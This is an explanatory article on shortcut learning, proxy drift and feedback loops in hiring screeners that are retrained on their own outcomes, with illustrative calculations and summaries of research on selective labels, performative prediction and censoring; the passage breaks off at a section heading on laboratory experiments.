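# Shortcut learning and proxy drift in hiring systems that keep learning

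## Shortcuts, proxies and hiring systems that keep learning

Shortcut learning in hiring occurs when software that scores job applications learns to reward features that happened to accompany success in its training data, instead of evidence that a person can do the job. The problem takes a different form when employers keep updating the software after deployment, because the applicants it favours this year supply much of the data for next year's version.

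Suppose an employer retrains its screener every quarter on the people it hired in the quarter before. (A screener is any software that scores, ranks or filters applications, whether a purpose-built model or a large language model working from a prompt.) In spring, most of the successful applicants used a résumé template from one university's careers office, and that university happened to send the firm an unusually strong group. The retrained model gives the template a positive weight. By autumn anyone can download the template, and it no longer separates strong applicants from weak ones, but the screener still scores its users higher. Since template users now reach recruiters more often than others, the next batch of hires includes many of them, and the template is again associated with success in the next round of training data. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions change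 the data it later learns from.

The template is a surface feature, a property of how an application looks or reads (layout, length, file type, fluency, phrasing) that does not affect the evidence of qualification. Competence evidence is the job-relevant content (skills, tasks done, years of experience). No employer can observe ability itself from a document, so both serve as proxies, which are measurable features or outcomes that people use in place of something they cannot observe directly. Hiring requires proxies, so relying on one does not by itself make a screener faulty. "Shortcut" is a narrower term for a decision rule that works on a model's training and test data but fails when an incidental correlation changes.

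Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Proxy drift is a change over time in how well a proxy tracks what it stands for, or in how much weight an updated system gives the proxy. "Proxy drift" is a descriptive label, not a standard technical term.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Machine-learning researchers had long studied shortcut learning under separate names, including dataset bias and anti-causal learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought this work together under a single name. Another of the older names comes from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its questioners.

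Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new examples from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works in all three cases, so only the last kind of data can distinguish it from a shortcut. In a toy experiment, they trained a small neural network on images in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify objects by their position and ignore their shape.

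The employer with the template would not discover the shortcut through the usual check on a new model, which is to test it on a random portion of the data set aside for that purpose. The template predicts hiring in that portion just as well as in the rest, so a model that relies on it would still score well. Collecting more applications from the same spring would not help either. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as a dataset grows, and they count Amazon's résumé-screening tool among their examples.

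*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by David Steinmann and colleagues at TU Darmstadt, gives a more formal definition. It describes a task as a mapping from a set of input features to a target, and identifies the subset of inputs that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and an input outside that subset is spurious, even if it is perfect. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

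Whether a feature counts as a shortcut then depends on who decides what is relevant. The survey's running example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but uses the background of the photograph. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant. Hiring has the same ambiguity. Fluent prose is evidence of competence in an application for a copywriting job but mostly a surface feature in one for a welding job, and many office jobs fall somewhere between. Showing a shortcut in Geirhos's sense therefore requires test data in which the correlation has changed, whereas showing one in Steinmann's sense requires an argument about what the job demands.

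The survey also distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations exist in reality, as when waterbirds spend more time near water. Sampling-induced correlations arise when selection bias makes the dataset a distorted sample of reality. In the opening case, the template's correlation with candidate strength begins as world-induced, since coached students really were stronger that spring, and can persist as sampling-induced once the firm learns mainly from people whom the screener let through. Steinmann and colleagues say that models tend towards a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one, which could explain why a model would prefer the template to the work history beside it. Résumés fit that description fairly well, because a template is either present or absent, while "led a cross-functional project" could mean almost anything.

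### From application to recorded outcome

A typical screening pipeline has five stages: software extracts text from the application, a model scores it, the system ranks or filters the scores, a recruiter decides, and a database records what happened. Surface features can enter or drop out at each stage.

Extraction may remove layout entirely. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares language models with a commercial hiring model, describes a parser that masks personal information and converts each résumé to a standard format for the models downstream. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a Fortune 500 company whose software reduced applications to a fixed set of variables, so even the human recruiters generally saw neither cover letters nor résumé formatting. The template in the opening case could do little direct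 harm in such a pipeline. Phrasing is harder to remove because applicants state the facts in their own words. Layout can also still affect the result indirectly, if the parser misreads an unusual page and leaves out the applicant's experience.

The best evidence on scoring and filtering in real use comes from assessment games rather than résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model built for the position turns their play into a score between 0 and 1. In the analysis, a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend", and 41.8% of applications on average received this result. In practice, some clients divide the recommended group in two, and others receive five tiers. Positions drew an average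 of 2,404 applications, too many for employers to review by hand, so a low score usually meant rejection.

Very few applicants get far enough past the recruiter to have an outcome. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and 90% of interviews led to no hire. The data cover 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, of which 4,892 led to an interview. Nobody knows how an interview would have gone for the remaining 83,774. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are visible only for the people whom the recruiter or the system selected. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that would pick 50 theatre majors when recruiters had interviewed only five. The model can learn only from those five results, and if recruiters chose the five for some merit that the data do not capture, it will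 overestimate the other 45.

The outcome recorded in the database becomes the training label, which the next version of the model tries to predict. Employers can choose from several labels, all of which are proxies.

| Label | What it records | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | A recruiter or screener passed the application on | Ability. The label copies the tastes and mistakes of whoever drew up the list |
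| Interviewed | The firm thought the applicant worth an interviewer's time | Ability again, and the number of interview slots that month also affects it |
| Hired | The firm made an offer and the applicant accepted | The potential of people it never interviewed. A rival's better offer looks the same as a rejection |
| Rated | A manager's judgement of the employee's work | The work itself, wherever the manager is biased. It arrives late and only for hires |
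| Retained | The person still works there | Quality. Good employees leave for better jobs and mediocre ones stay |

Li and colleagues describe two common practices that make the problem worse. Some vendors train models to predict the recruiter's interview decision, which lets them use every application on file. Others predict hiring but enter a zero for everyone who never got an interview, which treats rejection at the first stage as proof that the applicant lacked potential. Both practices confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. Li and colleagues instead trained only on interviewed applicants, but conceded that offers and hires still depend on managers' discretion.

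The pymetrics training label is closest to retention. For each client, the vendor uses game results from at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. A model trained this way learns to distinguish the client's current staff from people in general. Whether it can distinguish good staff from bad depends heavily on which employees the client nominates. The research did not test validity, meaning how well the score ranks candidates by the quality it is meant to measure.

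### How a deployed system changes

An adaptive system is a deployed system whose behaviour changes because of data gathered in use. Not every screening model is adaptive. Li and colleagues remark that firms commonly train a model once and keep it, and they had to build their own updating version, which they retrained after every 100 applicants in a simulation on past data. The rest of the mechanism does not apply to a model that is never updated, except that conditions may change until the model no longer fits them.

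Scheduled retraining is the simplest form of adaptation. The employer or vendor refits the model every month or quarter, on either all past data or only a recent stretch. Other systems retrain when something seems wrong. Khan and Sadaoui (2026) describe the general procedure in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. The software keeps a sliding window of recent cases, compares predictions with true outcomes, and retrains on the window once a measure such as the error rate crosses a threshold. Some systems restart completely, while *The Window Dilemma* (2026) mentions models that replace only their poorly performing parts. Window length matters a good deal in hiring, where outcomes are scarce. A short window keeps up with a changing labour market, but it also lets one unusual quarter, with its one popular template, dominate what the model learns.

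Online updating follows no schedule. The model adjusts as each new case or small batch arrives, without testing whether anything has changed. Khan and Sadaoui call this passive adaptation. They consider it useful for slow changes but say it takes a lot of computing time.

Rankings can also adapt to recruiters' behaviour long before anyone is hired. *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example* (2017) describes how LinkedIn's engineers built training labels from the logs of its search tool for recruiters. They gave the top relevance grade to candidates whom a recruiter had messaged and a middling grade to those whom a recruiter had only clicked on. Messages cost recruiters money, so sending one was a fairly serious sign of interest. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) gave the key business measure as messages that candidates had answered favourably,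 and *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018) recommended optimising models for the same event. These accounts are old, and LinkedIn may well work differently now. Such signals are still attractive because they arrive within hours or days, while a performance rating takes a year. But a click reflects what caught a recruiter's eye, and that is when a candidate's presentation is most likely to matter.

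A fixed large language model does not learn from screening résumés, although people often speak of screeners built on one as learning from use. The model's internal weights are the same after its millionth résumé as after its first. The screening system can still change, because people change the prompt and settings around the model. An employer might put five recent successful applications into the prompt as examples and refresh them every quarter. If four of the five share a template, that pattern is in the prompt when the model scores the next applicant, and the effect can resemble retraining. Someone may also rewrite the instructions after recruiters complain about a batch of candidates, or raise the cut-off score.

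The vendor may also replace the model, and scores can then shift suddenly for reasons that have nothing to do with the employer's own hires. Strictly, a replacement makes the system adaptive only if the vendor drew on data from the system's use. This distinction makes no practical difference to an applicant, but anyone who wants to explain a change in scores needs to know whether the vendor used such data.

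### Weight, meaning and applicant pool

Discussions of drift in hiring often conflate three changes: the model weights a feature differently, the feature's meaning changes, or different people apply. Each can happen without the others, and they require different responses.

The technical terms are of limited help because authors use them differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(x, y), as concept drift. Khan and Sadaoui divide this into real drift, a change in the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y | x), and virtual drift, a change in the mix of inputs, P(x). Real drift, which is concept drift in the narrow sense, corresponds to the change of meaning, and virtual drift, also called covariate shift, corresponds to the change of applicant pool. Neither formula includes the model's weight on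 a feature, because the formulas describe applicants and outcomes, while the weight is part of the software. The weight can rise because of chance patterns in a small batch of hires, even when applicants and jobs have not changed.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily a feature's meaning becomes tied to the applicant pool. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones use the template. Then 75% of template users are strong, and the template is a decent proxy. If the template becomes universally available and weak applicants also adopt it at a 60% rate, the share of strong applicants among template users drops to 50%, the same as in the whole pool, and the template carries no information. Its meaning has changed even though the pool has not. If applicants instead keep their original habits but a recession brings in many more weak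 applicants, so that only 20% of the pool is strong, the share among template users falls to about 43%. In this case, the template's meaning has changed because the pool did.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call the recession case confounder drift. A confounder is a common cause of two things, in this case using the template and doing well in the job. When the distribution of the confounder changes, the observed link between the feature and the outcome can change too, even though the process that produces the outcome has not. In their medical example, sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover, so a change in how sick the patients are changes how effective the treatment appears without changing its actual effect. A model that keeps updating may follow these changes in a spurious correlation as if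 they reflected changes in the thing it predicts. If nobody has measured the confounder, observational data alone are not enough to tell whether its distribution or the process that produces the outcome has changed.

An employer can check for a change in the model's weight fairly directly, by running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of applications. Any difference in scores must come from the system. The employer can also detect a change in the pool without waiting for outcomes, at least in the features it records. A change in meaning is harder to detect. In tests on fraud data, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) found that monitoring the inputs caught every simulated change in their distribution, but that no method working without outcomes could detect a change in how the inputs related to outcomes if the inputs themselves stayed the same. Fraud investigators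 eventually learn whether many of the transactions they let through were fraudulent, but an employer rarely learns anything about the people it turned away. If the screener favoured the template, those people are disproportionately the ones who did not use it.

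## Theory: why a screener updated on recent outcomes comes to reward style

A single update can be enough to shift a screener towards style. The example below uses a linear model and invented numbers. The screener uses two inputs from each application, the competence evidence and a measure of style that combines all the surface features. The employer standardises both to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one so that their weights are comparable. The score is a weighted sum of the two, and an update chooses the weights that best fit the recorded outcomes.

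Three correlations determine the weights. Call the correlation of competence evidence with the outcome r_C, the correlation of style with the outcome r_S, and the correlation between the two features ρ. Then

style weight = (r_S − ρ·r_C) / (1 − ρ²)

and swapping r_S and r_C gives the weight on competence evidence. Capable people tend to write slightly better applications, so style goes with success to some extent even if it has no value of its own. The subtraction in the formula takes that part away. With r_C = 0.40 and ρ = 0.20, the part to remove is 0.08. If r_S is exactly 0.08, style gets a weight of zero, competence evidence gets 0.40, and the score correlates 0.40 with the outcome. That correlation is the screener's validity, provided that the recorded outcome is a fair measure of ability.

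Now the employer updates the screener on a recent window in which r_S was 0.35. Style gets a weight of 0.28, and the weight on competence evidence falls to 0.34, although competence evidence predicts success as well as before. Its weight falls because the two features overlap, and the update assigns some of their shared predictive power to style.

| | Old weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
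| Weight on style | 0 | 0.28 |
| Weight on competence evidence | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Validity in the recent window | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Validity once r_S is back at 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An analyst who compared the two versions on the recent data would see validity rise from 0.40 to 0.49 and approve the update. When the correlation returns to its usual level, the updated screener is worse than the one it replaced.

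The update may still have been worthwhile, because rewarding style picked better people while style really was correlated with success. With these numbers, the update improves hiring overall if the unusual correlation lasts for at least 45% of the time the new weights are in use. The employer has to decide whether to update without knowing how long the correlation will last, and the validity figure of 0.49 doesn't help predict that.

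### Small windows and many features

In a small sample, chance alone can raise a measured correlation from 0.08 to 0.35. The company that Li and colleagues studied made about 490 hires in 40 months, or about 37 a quarter. If the true correlation is 0.08 and the employer has outcomes for 40 hires, the measured correlation will be 0.35 or more about 4% of the time. That would be tolerable for one feature, but a résumé has many surface features, including fonts, margins, bullet points, sentence length and file type. If twenty of them are unrelated to each other and each has a true correlation of 0.08, the chance that at least one reaches 0.35 is about 57% with 40 hires and practically zero with 400.

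Testing the new weights on held-out cases would catch many of these flukes, since a chance pattern rarely repeats in a second sample. But holding out a fifth of 40 hires leaves only eight people to test on, far too few to measure a correlation reliably. A held-out sample also doesn't help if the correlation was real for that quarter, as it was with the coached students' template.

A longer window dilutes an unusual quarter. If the employer pools it with three ordinary ones, the measured correlation is about 0.15 and style gets a weight of 0.07 instead of 0.28. But the unusual quarter then stays in the training data for a year.

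### Features that are easy to extract

Linear regression weights a feature by how well it predicts, after allowing for the other features. Neural networks, by contrast, tend to learn simple functions when several would fit the data, which is called simplicity bias. This bias gives surface features an advantage that does not depend on small samples.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they built artificial datasets in which each example was a list of 100 numbers that mixed a core feature with a shortcut feature. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often than that. They made the shortcut more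 available by scaling up its share of the input.

When the two features were equally predictive, the trained networks relied on the more available one. With enough scaling, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Adding layers strengthened this bias. Linear networks showed almost none of it, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

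Hermann and colleagues also derived the effect mathematically for a very wide two-layer network, using several approximations. They found that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is availability and μ is a measure of predictive strength that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 75% of the time has a μ of about 0.67, so the network would be more sensitive to the weaker feature once it was roughly twice as available.

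The two properties may not be independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut became more available to a network as its correlation with the true label increased. If this carries over to hiring, a quarter in which style happened to go with success would make style both more predictive and easier to learn.

Extending this result to text is an inference, because Hermann and colleagues tested only lists of numbers and images. Their image results are a fairly close parallel. A standard image network relied more on the colour of a large shape than on the colour of a small one, even when the small one was the better guide. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising the bird. A template is like a background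 because it covers the whole page, while the evidence that someone can manage a budget may be half a sentence near the bottom.

### Repeated updates

A single bad update would do limited harm if the next batch of data corrected it, but that depends on where the labels come from. When the label is a recruiter's decision to shortlist, and recruiters see the screener's score before they decide, the new labels reflect some of the weight the screener already gave to style.

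The simplest description of this, again as an illustration, is

w(t+1) = b + λ·w(t)

where w(t) is the weight on style after update t, b is the recruiters' own taste for style, and λ is how far they follow the score. At λ = 0 they ignore it, and at λ = 1 they adopt its preferences completely and add their own on top.

If b = 0.10 and λ = 0.6, a screener that starts with no weight on style moves to 0.10 at the first update, then to 0.16, 0.20 and 0.22, and settles at 0.25, because 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. In general, the weight settles at b/(1 − λ). Here that is two and a half times the weight recruiters would have chosen alone. Nobody in the process wants a weight of 0.25, but the recruiters' decisions and the screener's scores now both reflect it, so comparing them would reveal no problem.

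Suppose a freak quarter like the one above adds 0.28 to the weight, and every later quarter is normal. Each update keeps a fraction λ of the excess. At λ = 0.6, the excess falls to 0.04 after four quarterly updates and below a tenth of its original size after five. At λ = 0.95, it is still 0.23 after a year, and it takes 14 updates to halve and 45 to shrink to a tenth. For an employer that retrains every quarter, 45 updates take more than eleven years, by which time the template will have gone out of fashion and most of the recruiters will have left.

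The formula fails at high values of λ. With b = 0.10 and λ = 0.95, it gives a resting level of 2.0, but a standardised weight in this example cannot go much above 1. Something else must stop the growth first, such as recruiters noticing that the shortlist looks odd. The value of λ is probably highest where recruiters have no time to form their own view, as with the oversubscribed positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied.

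In this equation, a feedback loop cannot sustain a preference for style permanently without a continuing source, though that source may be small. If recruiters have no taste for style, so that b = 0, the resting level is zero for any λ below 1. The effect of a shock then fades, though this may take years.

### Stable models and optimal models

The resting level of 0.25 is an example of what *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a performatively stable model. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. The paper's standard example is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and so makes default more likely.

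Because people act on a model's predictions, each model produces its own data. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is measured on the data it produces. Stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction.

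In the hiring version of the coin example, an applicant either uses the template or does not. Applicants who use it have a 50% + μ + ε·θ chance of an interview, and everyone else has a 50% − μ − ε·θ chance. Here μ is the recruiters' own preference for the template, θ is the model's weight on it, and ε is how strongly recruiters respond to that weight. The stable weight is μ/(1 − ε), which has the same form as b/(1 − λ). The optimal weight is μ/(1 − 2ε).

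With μ = 0.10 and ε = 0.3, the stable weight is 0.14. A model with this weight correctly predicts that 64% of template users and 36% of others will get an interview. The optimal weight is 0.25. A model with this weight predicts 75% and 25%, but the true rates under its influence are 67.5% and 32.5%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it exaggerates the value of the template. This pushes recruiters further towards template users, which makes outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

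"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so the word is misleading if one has fairness or good hiring in mind. In this example, an employer that found the optimal model would make its recruiters more biased towards the template than one that simply kept retraining. If the template is unrelated to ability, neither model is good, because the calculation does not include the quality of the people hired.

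Predictions can therefore be accurate even when they influence the outcomes they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to build predictors that shape the data and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. A close match between a vendor's scores and later interview decisions may only show that the scores influenced those decisions.

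Retraining does not always arrive at a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function (the formula that penalises errors) is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere, and if the data shift only mildly when the model changes. Specifically, they require ε < γ/β, where ε is now a general measure of how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their toy examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more and always 1 if it predicts less, so with each retraining the prediction switches between 1 and 0 forever.

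In a hiring version of this, everyone would copy a template as soon as the screener rewarded it, making it uninformative. The next update would stop rewarding it, and only careful applicants would keep using it, so it would become informative again. This would require applicants to know what the screener rewards and to react quickly and in large numbers.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) studies the same problem for neural networks, treating the data as a response to a model's predictions rather than to its internal parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a variant that penalises large changes between successive versions of the model. In the hiring illustration, this penalty would reduce the effect of an unusual quarter, for much the same reason that a longer window would.

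Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast with the data, but the bound on the gap between them grows with ε. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the optimal model's error is never higher than the stable model's. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows how large the difference can be, with an example where methods that look for a stable model converge on the one with the highest performative error of all. This happens when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges, so there is no sign of trouble.

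The framework also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. That is a strong assumption for a labour market. If a new writing tool lets everyone produce fluent text, applicants would respond differently to a screener that had already stabilised, and it could no longer be assumed to be stable.

### Applicants who adapt

Applicants respond to screeners too, when they know or guess what gets a high score. Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies this as a game. The institution announces a rule, and each person then changes their features if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction in which these individual choices change the data. Retraining converges here under the same conditions as in the general case, and it reaches a rule whose error is close to that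 of the best rule the institution could have announced in advance.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, explains the main difference between strategic models and performative prediction. Strategic models specify what people want and how hard it is for them to change. Performative prediction specifies neither and assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, whatever the reason. Strategic models are more useful for hiring, because how hard it is for people to change determines who gains.

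Perdomo and colleagues use a quadratic penalty in their credit-scoring simulation, so small changes take little effort and large ones quickly take a lot. If the same penalty applies to style, an applicant who gains w points for each unit of style, and incurs a penalty of (change)²/(2k) for altering it, will raise their style by k·w. Here k measures how easily that person can polish an application.

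If k is the same for everybody, all applicants improve their style by the same amount and the ranking does not change, even though they have spent time and money. The ranking changes when k varies from person to person, for example because some have a careers office or a good writing tool and others do not. Style then measures access to help as well as whatever it measured before. If access has little to do with ability, the correlation between style and the outcome falls, and a model that learns from fair performance records will eventually reduce the weight it gives to style. A model that learns from shortlisting decisions lacks this correction, because the recruiters who produce its labels may keep preferring polished applications long after polish has stopped predicting the outcome.

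Applicants also polish their writing in proportion to w, the weight on style. This limits how useful style can be as a proxy. The limit is weaker for evidence of competence, because a reader can check a licence or a previous job but not who wrote a paragraph.

### People who never enter the data

All of this assumes that the next batch of data includes enough people of every kind to reveal the screener's mistakes. With selective labels it may not, and then retraining can't correct them.

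Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, call this censoring. A system censors a group if it gives the group negative predictions in every period and so never observes a label for anyone in it. They name hiring as a setting where this can happen, although their simulations are framed as lending. Censoring is not always harmful. If everyone in the group would have failed in the job, the system is right to reject them. But its records look the same whether they would have failed or excelled.

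In one simulation by Chien and colleagues, the group made up 15% of applicants, and the first training set contained none of its successful members. A hundred new applicants arrived in each of 12 periods, and the system retrained after every period on the people it had approved. It approved 0% of the group. An otherwise identical system whose first training set included successful members of the group approved 58.6%. In some other set-ups, the system approved a few members, 2.7% in one case, but retraining did not solve the problem in any of the set-ups.

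This did not show up in the system's performance figures. Chien and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random successful case above a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The censoring system had an AUC of 0.795 on the data it had collected, but 0.671 on an unbiased sample of all applicants. The system without censoring had 0.779 on its collected data and 0.777 on the unbiased sample. An owner who could see only the collected data would have wrongly judged the censoring system to be better.

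Chien and colleagues identify other causes besides a group missing from the first training set. A temporary rise in the cut-off score can have the same effect if the next versions of the model learn from the narrower set of people who passed. So can a shift in the group's features, or errors in the labels. Their numerical example of label errors fits performance ratings well. A group has 100 members, of whom 70 are good, but the records wrongly mark 40% of the good ones as bad. The records then list 42 members as good and 58 as bad, and a model that predicts the more common outcome rejects all 100. If managers mark down people whose reports are clumsily written, clumsy writers could disappear from the data in this way even though most of them do the job well.

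Style alone would rarely produce complete censoring. With a weight of 0.28 on style and 0.34 on competence evidence, a very strong applicant with a plain résumé still gets a high score, so the model keeps getting evidence that people with plain résumés can do good work. The danger is greater when a model treats combinations of features separately. Applicants with plain résumés and no degree might all fall below the cutoff, including those with ten years of relevant experience. Letting a few low-scoring applicants through at random would produce the missing labels, with some downside for the employer and possibly for the applicants.

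### When selection reverses a bias

Selective labels can lead an algorithm to reverse a recruiter's bias instead of reproducing it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) models a case in which the more a manager discriminates against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the performance of the manager's hires favours that group.

This happens because a biased manager holds the disfavoured group to a higher standard. In the model, the manager sees some things that are recorded in the data and some that are not, such as how the candidate came across in conversation. Members of the disfavoured group have to be better on the unrecorded things to get hired. Those who are hired therefore perform better than others with the same recorded qualifications, and the algorithm attributes the difference to their group.

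Rambachan and Roth write about race, but the argument works equally well for layout. Take applicants whose recorded qualifications are identical and whose true productivity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the same average of 0.5 for template users and everyone else. The recruiter can judge productivity from an interview but has a soft spot for the template, and hires template users above 0.4 and others only above 0.6. What the model learns depends on the label:

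| Label and training data | Template users | Others | Effect on the recruiter's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, among hires only | 0.70 | 0.80 | Reversed |
| The decision to hire, among all applicants | 0.60 | 0.40 | Inherited |
| Performance, with zero for everyone rejected | 0.42 | 0.32 | Inherited |

These invented numbers follow the pattern that Rambachan and Roth prove in general. The two lower rows correspond to the two vendor practices that Li and colleagues criticised. The same recruiter, with the same preference and applicants, can produce a model that either rewards or penalises the template.

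A model can reverse the recruiter's bias and still be inaccurate. Both groups in the example have a true average of 0.5, so the figure of 0.80 for applicants without the template is further from the truth than the 0.70 for those with it. The error happens to favour the people the recruiter disfavoured. Rambachan and Roth separate these two senses of bias. Their result concerns only how predictions change as the recruiter becomes more biased, and does not show that the resulting model is fair.

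The result depends on several conditions, which hiring meets unevenly. First, recruiters must have useful information that is missing from the data. This is plausible for interviews, but much less so for a recruiter who spends a few seconds on a résumé that the software has also processed. If the software alone decides, there is no reversal, because applicants with the same record get the same treatment. Those who get through are then a fair sample of the people with that record, and the model's estimates for them are about right. There is still the problem Chien and colleagues describe, that nobody with certain records gets through.

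The recruiter's preference must also be a taste, not a reasonable inference from style to ability, and the performance label must be unbiased. Rambachan and Roth assume an unbiased label but say that bias in the label is often a serious concern. If the manager who rates new staff also likes polished writing, template users will get higher ratings for the same work, and the label will reintroduce the preference. In the example above, a ratings bonus of more than 0.10 would cancel the reversal.

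Their model covers one round of training. Extending it to repeated updates is speculative, but the recursion suggests that an excess weight on style can correct itself. If recruiters lower the bar for applicants with a high style score, and the screener learns from unbiased performance data, then a heavy weight on style in one round leads to weaker hires among stylish applicants and a lower weight in the next. This is equivalent to making λ negative. With λ = −0.6, an excess weight of 0.28 would become −0.17, then 0.10, then −0.06. The excess alternates in sign and shrinks toward zero, so recruiters' reliance on the score now reduces the error.

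### Which loops occur in hiring

These mechanisms act on different parts of the process, so a remedy for one may not help with another. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops by the part of the process that the decision changes. They derived five types from the structure of an automated decision system and checked them against 24 papers. They use hiring as an example only for the loop that runs through the training data. The other hiring examples in the table extend what they say about university admissions, lending and recommendations.

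| Loop | What the decision changes | How it would look in hiring | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML model | Which labelled cases enter the training data | The employer sees outcomes only for people it hired | Representation: some people are missing from the data |
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Applicants with plain résumés stop applying after several rejections | Representation |
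| Individual | The person's real qualities | Rejected applicants miss out on experience, or take a course | Historical: real differences that past treatment caused |
| Feature | The recorded features, but not the qualities behind them | Applicants restyle their résumés to suit the screener | Measurement: the record is a worse guide for some people than for others |
| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone records it | A high score makes a recruiter more likely to shortlist | Measurement |

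The loop in the recursion, where recruiters follow the score and their decisions become labels, fits the outcome type. Censoring belongs to the ML model type. Strategic behaviour can be of the individual or the feature type, and Pagan and colleagues call it adversarial in both cases. They say researchers often find the two hard to distinguish, but the difference matters to employers because an applicant who learns bookkeeping to satisfy the screener becomes a better candidate, while one who only learns to write "proficient in bookkeeping" does not.

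Several feedback loops can run at once. If a screener rewards the template, recruiters may shortlist applicants who use it. Other applicants may be left out of the training data, and some may stop applying while the rest switch to the template. Shortlisting keeps the template's weight in the screener high, but switching makes the template a weaker signal, so their combined effect is hard to predict from either alone.

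Pagan and colleagues also object to the common labels "positive" and "negative" for loops, since some people use "positive" to mean "amplifying" and others use it to mean "desirable". They prefer to ask whether the system settles, and whether it settles in a good state. A loop can reduce bias. In their simulated recommender system, one loop removed an initial error in one group's records, because each recommendation produced better information about what the group's members liked.

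### Amplification, fading and reversal

When recruiters have some preference for style and the labels copy decisions that the score has influenced, the loop amplifies that preference. The final weight on style is then b/(1 − λ), which exceeds b whenever λ is between 0 and 1. The preference can also come from biased performance ratings. If λ reaches 1, the equation has no steady state, and the weight rises until something outside the equation stops it.

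A preference that the screener picked up by chance fades when λ is below 1 and nothing renews it. It fades fastest when labels come from people who have not seen the score. Applicants can speed this up by copying the favoured style, provided that the labels measure work rather than presentation. But if the screener rejects everyone in a group, the employer gets no outcome data on that group, so retraining cannot correct an error about it.

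Reversal requires that the human selector has useful private information, that the selector's preference is a matter of taste, and that the performance labels are free of that preference. An employer could meet these conditions at one stage of hiring and fail them at another. A model that ranks résumés might learn from shortlisting decisions and amplify a taste for polish, while a second model for the final round learns from sales figures and penalises polish. Changing the first model's label from "shortlisted" to "sales in the first year" could reverse the loop without changing the features, though the employer would have to wait a year to see whether it had.

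None of the theoretical works measured b or λ among real recruiters, and an employer can't use the equations to tell which case it is in without those numbers. It could estimate both by hiding the score from recruiters for a random share of applications. The decisions made without the score would show the recruiters' own taste, and comparing them with the decisions made with it would show how far recruiters follow the screener.

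## Laboratory experiments on models trained on misleading features

Laboratory researchers can decide which misleading feature goes into the training data and when it stops predicting the label, so they can measure effects that the theory only assumes. None of the experiments here uses real hiring records, and most use images with a planted cue such as a coloured square. The experiments can show that a mechanism occurs in trained models, but not how often it occurs in employers' hiring systems or how much damage it does there.

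### Style and syntax as shortcuts

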